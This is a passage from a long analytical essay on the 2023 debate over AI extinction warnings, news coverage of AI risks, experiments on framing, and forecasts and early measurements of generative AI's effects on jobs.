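It is unclear how much the statement changed by itself. On the day it came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that extinction risk had already gone mainstream, with mentions by 10 Downing Street and in a White House strategy document. Meyer (2023) was sure, in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, that most Americans saw an existential threat because "a host of big names" kept telling them about one. Such warnings may be part of the reason, but the Monmouth poll had found widespread worry eight years earlier.

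### The Bletchley summit

In a speech in late October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the center's sentence but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk for now. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, but left out the word "extinction".

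Discussion around the summit also turned to jobs. In an open letter co-organized by Britain's Trades Union Congress, more than 100 organizations and campaigners had complained that the summit shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most. When Sunak interviewed Musk on the last evening, some of the most quoted remarks were about employment, including Musk's prediction that there would come a point where "no job is needed".

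### Who gained from talk of extinction

Critics argued that the people building AI were warning about it because the warnings served their interests. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", because businesses and governments will be afraid to be without a technology powerful enough to end humanity. He also thought the warning cost companies little. They would have to spend real money to reduce bias, surveillance, energy use and the displacement of labour, whereas acting on extinction would probably mean white papers, workshops and some donations to laboratories.

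Lazar and colleagues, writing on the website of the AI research group fast.ai, mainly argued that the industry leaders who signed would "further cement their power" through the rules they were calling for against future rogue systems. Altman's licensing proposal shows how this might happen. Only systems above a threshold of capability would need a licence, which would spare small companies at first. But a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold and would need a licence, which OpenAI has the lawyers and test results to get. Someone who sincerely feared AI would propose the same threshold, since the danger is supposed to come from the most capable systems.

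Others thought talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, a claim known as crowding out. Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, wrote in June that he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. In Ng (2023), *Existential Risk?*, he argued that regulators busy keeping AI away from nuclear weapons were not passing laws on privacy, transparency or monopoly, which would be "less convenient for tech companies". He included job displacement among the risks he considered real. He said he respected Hinton and Bengio, and planned to talk to people who might change his mind.

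Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm distracted from more pressing threats. Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly for organizing staff against a military contract. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI was already harming low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that waiting for a danger that also reached "the most privileged person in the entire world" implied that harm to everyone else did not count until then. Hinton had given her some grounds for this criticism. He had said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms, were not as "existentially serious" as his own, according to Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

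### Sincerity and self-interest

Marketing is a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Yudkowsky had nothing to sell and wanted the industry shut down. Hinton had left his company, and many signatories were academics. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the AI textbook, had published a book on the problem of control in 2019. But people with no commercial interest can still have other interests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for research on such risks, had funded the Center for AI Safety, and researchers who study extinction risk benefit when others think it is important.

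People on both sides also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing models that anyone could download, and licensing might have restricted those releases. Marc Andreessen, whose essay Ng praised for comparing the fears to earlier moral panics, invests in technology companies. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his financial stake should discount their reassurances for the same reason.

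Statements people made before they had a stake are more informative. Altman wrote his line about the continued existence of humanity when he had no AI company to advertise, and at the televised Senate hearing he talked about better jobs when he could have talked about extinction. Both count in favour of his sincerity. Anonymous survey answers can't promote anyone's product, and many machine-learning researchers gave the danger some probability in the surveys of 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

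Private messages are better evidence still, and a few have become public. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later released in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email contains both worry and ambition. Someone can honestly believe that a danger is real and that he is the right person to handle it, even if the second belief suits his interests.

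The hardest test of whether people believe their own warnings is whether they will make sacrifices. Lazar and colleagues argued that any industry leaders who really thought that current systems or their successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. The usual reply is that if one company withdrew, its rivals would take the lead. Hinton said much the same about Google and Microsoft, and about the United States and China. But this reply applies only to a company stopping alone, and the pause letter had proposed a halt that would be public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors", with governments stepping in if necessary. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign that letter, perhaps because they doubted that anyone could verify a pause or that six months would help. They did sign the extinction statement, which required no sacrifice from them.

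Calo also cited Altman's warning, in the same month Altman signed the statement, that OpenAI might leave Europe if the European Union's rules proved too burdensome. Altman withdrew the threat within days. A few weeks in 2023 are too short a record to show whether a company's warnings were sincere or mostly advertising. A better test is whether, over the years, the company supports binding rules that cost it money and delay its own products, or favours rules that chiefly burden others.

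Calo already believed that most signatories were "genuinely concerned", so proof of their sincerity would not answer his main claim, which is about the effect of their warnings. One reader replied beneath his article that slowing AI down would also reduce the present harms, so the two causes need not compete. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms.

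### Is extinction a priority even if the warnings are honest?

Motives also have no bearing on whether the danger is real. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (one of them a Google vice president), mostly left motives aside and argued that extinction was too unlikely to be a global priority. It compared the case for worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning it outweighs any ordinary problem.

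That is a fair objection to assuming infinite harm, but the case for worrying doesn't depend on that assumption. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. Extinction clearly belongs beside pandemics at the first probability and clearly doesn't at the second. So the disagreement is mostly about the probability, which the 22-word statement didn't give.

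Richards and colleagues thought the risk of extinction was low because AI systems need people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and keep those people alive. It might decide that humans were superfluous only if machines took over that whole chain, and full automation would take long enough to give people many chances to notice and intervene. The researchers acknowledged that an AI with access to weapons of mass destruction could kill enormous numbers sooner, but they thought such weapons would be dangerous with or without superintelligence.

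Hinton had described almost the same order of events. AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running", he told his audience in May, "but after that, maybe not". He was much less confident that anyone would intervene in time. In this scenario, extinction comes only after machines have learned to do the work that keeps them running, so many people would already have lost their jobs.

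## What news coverage emphasised and how it affected readers

Before ChatGPT, newspapers wrote about AI mainly as a business and a source of useful inventions, and fear of job loss did not dominate. Extinction made front pages in 2023, but researchers who counted themes in AI news mostly found it in a small minority of stories. Coverage therefore did not simply switch from fear about jobs to fear of extinction.

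### Before and after ChatGPT

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) describes a count of AI stories in five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, which found that the main subjects were business and technology. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) examined the last two years before ChatGPT, using one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Trained coders recorded every interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. Progress, such as AI making daily life easier, accounted for 35.5% of these interpretations. Economic consequences accounted for 13.1%, a category that includes both profits and lost jobs, and favourable views of these consequences were clearly more common than unfavourable ones.

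The researchers also ran a computer program on the same articles. It put economic consequences at 16.7% and classed most of them as negative, which the researchers attributed to the program handling context poorly. Nearly all of the larger counts also rely on software, which is a reason for caution about them.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular free news sites in the US, Britain and India, and the monthly average rose from 132 to 842. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, which is an increase from about 50 articles a month to 377. Readers could find more than seven times as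 many stories that mentioned danger, mainly because there were six times as many stories about AI.

Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Warnings that named no specific threat also rose, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count, and some of these may have been about extinction. But the articles stop on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so they capture almost none of its effect on coverage.

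### Counting jobs and extinction separately

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the 16,312 that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. An article could count in several of them:

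| Harm | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job loss | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% |
| Abusive or dangerous content | 8.3% |
| Existential threats, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Economic harm appeared in about 10% of all 42,853 articles, more than three times as often as existential threats, which appeared in about 3%. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, though many of its choices were plausible alternatives. Such errors could change the 7.2% figure by a few percentage points but would be unlikely to put extinction above economic harm. Because the figures are averages over almost three years, they would hide any surge in 2023.

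The balance also depended on an outlet's political leaning. Existential threats appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), covers six countries and has no separate category for extinction. It found that right-wing American outlets reported social, economic and environmental harms in 25.7% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 35% to 40% elsewhere in the American press. In coverage of unsafe AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-wing outlets about unreliable chatbots.

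Spanish news coverage was the exception in mentioning danger to humanity more often than danger to the economy. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) searched for the word *riesgo* (risk) in 2,705 articles from six Spanish news outlets, published in the year after ChatGPT's release. They sorted the 547 passages that named who or what was in danger by hand. The largest category was civilization and humanity (27.7%), followed by individuals (26.5%), while the economy accounted for 17.9%.

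The search word probably picked up more stories about extinction than about job loss, because warnings of extinction tend to include phrases such as "existential risk", while a story about a firm replacing its translators may never mention risk. The top category also included autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns. The researchers split job losses between the categories for individuals and the economy, so no single figure covers them.

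Monthly figures from García-Orosa and colleagues show how closely talk of catastrophe followed events. In May and November 2023, 43% of the passages concerned civilization and humanity, compared with 21% in the other ten months. The researchers link the May peak to the extinction statement, but that came out on 30 May, so Hinton's resignation and Altman's Senate hearing earlier that month probably explain more of it. The Bletchley summit took place in November.

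*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analyses all 74 opinion articles about AI found in a search of the Swedish press from 2000 to October 2023. Near-term risks were central to 31 articles and long-term or existential risks to 11, while 32 made no argument about risk. Articles about near-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release. No computer scientist wrote any of the 11 articles about long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them.

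More recent counts focus on tone. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 Danish articles as positive and 21% as negative, but it covers only AI in Danish companies, where extinction would rarely come up. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) describes three leading US dailies as cautious and more focused on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, reports that North American news stresses caution more than news from other regions. None of these findings shows how much coverage extinction got in September 2026.

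Extinction was prominent at times in 2023, but outside Spain it was not the largest theme in any of these counts. It may have seemed larger because the stories featured famous people and alarming comparisons. All three newspapers discussed in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* often compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

### Agenda-setting and framing

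Agenda-setting is the theory that heavily covered issues come to seem important to readers, whatever the stories say about them. Framing theory concerns how the way stories present an issue affects what readers think of it. Readers who keep seeing AI described as a threat to office workers may come to think of it as a labour problem, while others who read just as many articles comparing it with nuclear weapons may think of it as a security problem.

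There is good evidence for agenda-setting, in which more coverage of an issue leads the public to regard it as more important, on issues other than AI. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck that found this effect for traditional news media. The evidence is weaker for AI. Coverage on popular sites grew sixfold within months, but three years later Americans still ranked AI low among political issues, although its ranking was rising.

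*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. People can worry about something without looking it up, so this doesn't settle whether the warnings made them more worried. But it gives no sign that the warnings made the public want to learn more about extinction.

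The evidence that framing affects readers is more direct, because researchers can show different stories to different people and compare their answers. García-Orosa and colleagues describe two examples. In one, people who saw AI presented as social progress supported it more than those who saw it presented as a Pandora's box. In the other, people took AI's risks more seriously when they read about it as a near-future technology than as a distant one. If that also holds for extinction, people will take a warning of extinction at an unspecified date less seriously than a warning of job losses next year.

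### The Zurich experiments

Critics in 2023 argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on readers in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

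The study had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

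Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe, present harms and benefits. In May and June they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

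| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28\* | | +0.25\* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18\* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

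The effect on beliefs about catastrophe was modest. The average rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 of every 100 participants moving up one point and the rest not moving. When the June participants answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the average rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In February it rose slightly, perhaps because reading about one danger made AI seem more dangerous in general. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since the end of humanity would be worse than biased software by almost any measure. They may have rated both impacts as high, or not taken the catastrophe literally.

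The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June. The published p-value implies a margin of error for June from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among the June participants, but a small one is possible. The June experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether the May fall came mainly from them.

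These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss other harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such headlines, because participants saw the material only once, and by 2024 many in the control group must have seen the same warnings in ordinary news. Self-reported ratings also let people raise one concern without lowering another, whereas space on a front page is limited. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, which force a choice, but the article's main results are ratings.

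The results fit framing better than agenda-setting because they concern what people believe about AI, not how important they think it is compared with health care or prices. But they fit framing only loosely, because the control group read nothing, and the headlines may have worked by telling people about a danger rather than by presenting a familiar subject in a new way. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

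### Jobs as a campaign message

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand stronger rules for AI, so they studied whether warnings get people to act, which is a separate question from whether they change beliefs. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

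Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People become defensive when reminded of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can connect to their own lives. Most people can imagine losing a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it measurably affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

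The paper comes from people at campaigning and policy organizations, which is a reason to doubt it, but a weaker one because the result did not suit them. They consider extinction a serious danger, and they reported that their most direct message had failed. They recommend talking about everyday harms partly to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

A message test measures what appeals to people in a survey, which is quite different from what makes them call a legislator. The search data also fit concern about children better than concern about jobs, since searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Ten months after the paper came out, extinction warnings came to dominate political debate about AI. The paper had questioned whether addressing people directly about existential risk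 was a viable strategy. That now looks too pessimistic, though warnings from the heads of AI companies may work differently from a campaigner's slogan.

### Money and legislation

Readers may be able to worry about both AI's present harms and extinction, but governments and foundations still have to choose which to prioritise. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a headline quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Zurich results as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

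The Spanish figures are limited evidence that talk of catastrophe did not push other subjects out of the news. When such talk peaked in November 2023, there were 16 passages about the economy, about twice the monthly average. Total coverage of AI had grown, and coverage of both subjects grew with it.

The record in government is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of official interest in extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the most powerful models. A committee of the British House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The two-day Bletchley summit better supports the critics, because ministers spent time there on extinction that they could not spend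 on jobs. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered matters related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers argued that other bodies were already dealing with those harms, and a summit of governments has reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders.

Some groups that work on AI's present harms got more money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

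None of this proves that the warnings helped, or even that they did no damage. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and fear of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI generally adds to the others. That seems plausible for a rule such as mandatory testing, which could catch both biased and dangerous systems, but less so for a grant that can go to only one applicant. The Ford Foundation's figures show that campaigners against present harms did not lose their funding in 2023, but not whether the foundation would have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

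## The job forecasts of 2023 and the first measured effects

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, two groups published estimates of how much work generative AI could speed up or take over. One group reported shares of tasks and workers, while the other converted a share of tasks into an estimate of 300 million jobs affected. Neither gave a date or an unemployment rate, so their estimates can't strictly be proved wrong by later job figures. Economists soon began to measure AI's effects on work, and the early effects were much worse for freelancers than for employees.

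### Scoring 19,265 tasks

Four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The second "GPTs" stands for "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US government database behind the Oxford estimate that 47% of jobs were at high risk. It listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. A task got the label E1 if ChatGPT alone could do that, E2 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would help enough.

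Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two labelled E1, four E2 and four E0. If only E1 tasks count, its exposure is 20%. If E2 tasks count fully as well, it is 60%. The researchers preferred to give E2 tasks half weight, because someone still has to build and pay for the software. This gives an exposure of 40%.

Using the preferred measure, they estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% exposure, and 19% in occupations with at least 50%. The invented occupation above would count towards the 80% and not towards the 19%. The second figure depends heavily on how much weight the unbuilt software gets:

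| What counts as exposed | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|
| Tasks a chatbot alone could speed up | 3% |
| Those, plus half weight for tasks needing extra software | 19% |
| Both kinds at full weight | 49% |

People and GPT-4 did the labelling separately. The researchers labelled the activities that plainly needed physical skill, and gave most of the rest to contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The contractors knew language models well, but they were not experts in most of the occupations and usually couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. The occupation matters for an activity such as carrying out sales and other financial transactions, which O\*NET lists both for online merchants and for the casino staff who cash customers' cheques in person.

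People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a chatbot alone would be enough. But each put only about 15% of tasks in that category, so two raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The two sets of scores were much closer when the researchers averaged them over whole occupations and included the extra software.

The ranking was nearly the reverse of what people had expected from robots. Exposure tended to rise with pay and was higher in jobs that need writing or programming. No workers in the occupations requiring the least preparation had more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with about a third of workers in occupations one step below the top level of preparation. Among the odd results, barbers were rated fairly exposed because the scores took little account of how much each task matters to the job.

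Eloundou and colleagues did not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. They also made no predictions about when firms would adopt the technology.

### From 13 activities to 300 million jobs

On 26 March, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They too began with O\*NET, which sorts work into 39 general activities. They judged that generative AI could automate 13 of these, including processing information and scheduling.

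Within those 13, they assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4, while analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals is a 6. They left out jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. They then averaged the share of each occupation's workload that AI could replace, weighted by the number of people employed. For the United States, this came to 25% of all work. The share ranged from 46% in office and administrative jobs to 1% in the cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds. Under other assumptions about robots and about how difficult the tasks could be, the total ranged from about 15% to 35%.

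For the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in poorer countries. That brought the share down to 18% of the world's work, which they described as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

The 300 million figure counts full-time equivalents. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four clerks, that would add one full-time job to the total, even though each clerk would still have three quarters of a job to do. The conversion is hard to reproduce. If 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion jobs, but more than 3 billion people were in work worldwide. The text contains no explanation for the gap, which may come from covering fewer countries or from converting part-time and informal work into full-time jobs.

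Hatzius and colleagues gave a much smaller estimate for the jobs that AI might replace. For illustration, they assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs with at least 50% exposure and help workers in jobs with 10% to 49%. That put 7% of US employment, or roughly 11 million people, in the first group and 63% in the second, with the remaining 30% unaffected. They expected most of the displaced workers to find other work, in only slightly less productive positions. They considered the analysis too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

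### The IMF's 60%

In 2026, Fortune cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that over 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. The estimate comes from a January 2024 staff paper, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), which used an existing index of how much the abilities an occupation needs overlap with what AI applications do. *Gen-AI* classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median.

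This makes the measure relative. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the median would rise too, and the share of highly exposed workers would stay the same. The 60% therefore reflects how many people in rich countries do office and professional work, not how much of that work AI can do.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then tried to separate people AI would help from people it might replace. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed because both work with text. But few societies are ready to let software rule on a case unsupervised, so AI is more likely to help judges than to replace them. Clerks have no such protection. The shares of workers in each group were:

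| | Highly exposed, AI more likely to help | Highly exposed, AI more likely to replace | Total highly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledged that the protection may not last. Similar rules partly protect radiologists' jobs, and a country with few doctors has good reason to relax them. Even in the protected group, workers who can't use AI may lose out to colleagues who can.

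### Which forecasts had a date

None of the three estimates included a date or an unemployment rate. Hatzius and colleagues expected a ten-year rise in productivity growth that would start only when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. They noted that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after the breakthroughs. Cazzaniga and colleagues thought the pace of adoption was hard to predict. All three estimates are therefore consistent with high exposure and stable employment in 2026, but they would also have been consistent with mass unemployment.

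*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites two later forecasts that can be tested against data. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Goldman Sachs's economists had suggested about 1.5 points, roughly twenty times as much, although the two estimates define productivity differently.

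In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani later forecast that AI would have a measurable effect on US output from 2027. They gave no year for effects on jobs, but still thought AI could ultimately automate about 25% of work in advanced economies.

### Faster work, especially for the weakest

The first well-known experiment ended before either of the March estimates came out. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their normal work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second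 task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same extra step. Professionals in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. People with access to it took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 18% higher. Among those with access, people who had written poorly on the first task improved most in quality, while strong writers kept their grades and finished sooner. The correlation between people's first and second grades was 0.14 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.41 in the control group.

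A third of the participants with access to ChatGPT handed in its first answer unedited. About half said they edited it, but they spent only about three minutes on average after pasting it in, and longer editing did not bring better grades. On average, people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. They added almost nothing on these tasks, which looks more like replacement than help. But Noy and Zhang had chosen short tasks that needed no facts about a particular company, and they expected smaller gains in real jobs.

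They also asked participants how they felt about AI's future effects on their occupation. Trying ChatGPT made people more worried and more excited. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later, although people who had been given ChatGPT remained more likely to use it at work.

The other study that shaped early opinion, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American businesses by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested replies. Because training and budget were limited, colleagues on the same team got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

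The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, and those with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months and no tool. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues had first reported 14% and 34%, in 2023; the newer figures come from a version of November 2024.)

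The pattern makes sense because the tool passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Agents who had followed its advice closely remained more productive during outages than they had been before they had the tool, so they had apparently learned from it.

A later randomized experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had similar results. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings. The 20% of agents with the lowest previous ratings improved most. This makes the earlier result more convincing, because the original came from one firm and an unusually early system.

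None of these results shows whether people lose their jobs because of AI. As with the ten translators, that depends on how much demand grows when the work gets quicker. Employers may also hire novices for jobs that used to require experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, and warned that they couldn't answer such questions from their study.

### Freelancers

Clients on freelance websites usually buy one piece of work at a time, so a change in demand appears within weeks. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou tracked freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest such sites, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023). After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in occupations such as copy-editing and proofreading got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, relative to freelancers in less affected fields. After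 image generators such as Midjourney came out, freelancers doing design and image work got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do, such as video and audio editing. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30%. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators came out.

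The 2% fall is in jobs per freelancer and the 21% fall is in job advertisements, so both can be true. If 100 jobs shared by 50 freelancers become 79 jobs shared by 40, each remaining freelancer still gets about two. An average over those 40 leaves out the ten who left, who lost the most. The two figures also come from different sites and use different comparison groups.

The data on translators show a similar pattern. Ole Teutloff and colleagues, in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell 20–50% below its expected trend, with jobs lasting one to three weeks affected most. Demand for machine-learning programmers grew by 24%, but few translators can quickly retrain for that work. Britain's Society of Authors surveyed nearly 800 of its members in January 2024, and 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already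 lost work to generative AI. The survey is weaker evidence because members who had lost work had more reason to reply.

Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best of them lost more than others. This is consistent with the experiments, in which AI helped the weakest participants most and did little harm to the strongest. A client who can get decent copy from a weak writer using ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT itself, has less reason to pay extra for a good writer.

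All of these are relative effects on particular websites. Some clients may have moved elsewhere, and demand for online writing might have slowed anyway after the pandemic. But the results were similar across different platforms and came soon after the release of tools that do this work, so AI is the most likely cause of much of the fall.

### Denmark

Employees are harder to study, because most statistics don't record who uses AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) got around this by linking Danish surveys about chatbots to official earnings records.

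With Statistics Denmark, they chose 11 occupations in which AI should have had an early effect: accountants, customer-support staff, financial advisers, human-resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to complete a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 did so each time. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces. Identity numbers linked every respondent to monthly tax records of pay, hours and occupation from before and after ChatGPT's release.

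Chatbots had spread widely by late 2024. About 43% of workers in these occupations had employers that encouraged chatbot use, and about 6% had employers that banned it. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and provided training, 93% of workers had tried one and 28% used one daily. In those workplaces, 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

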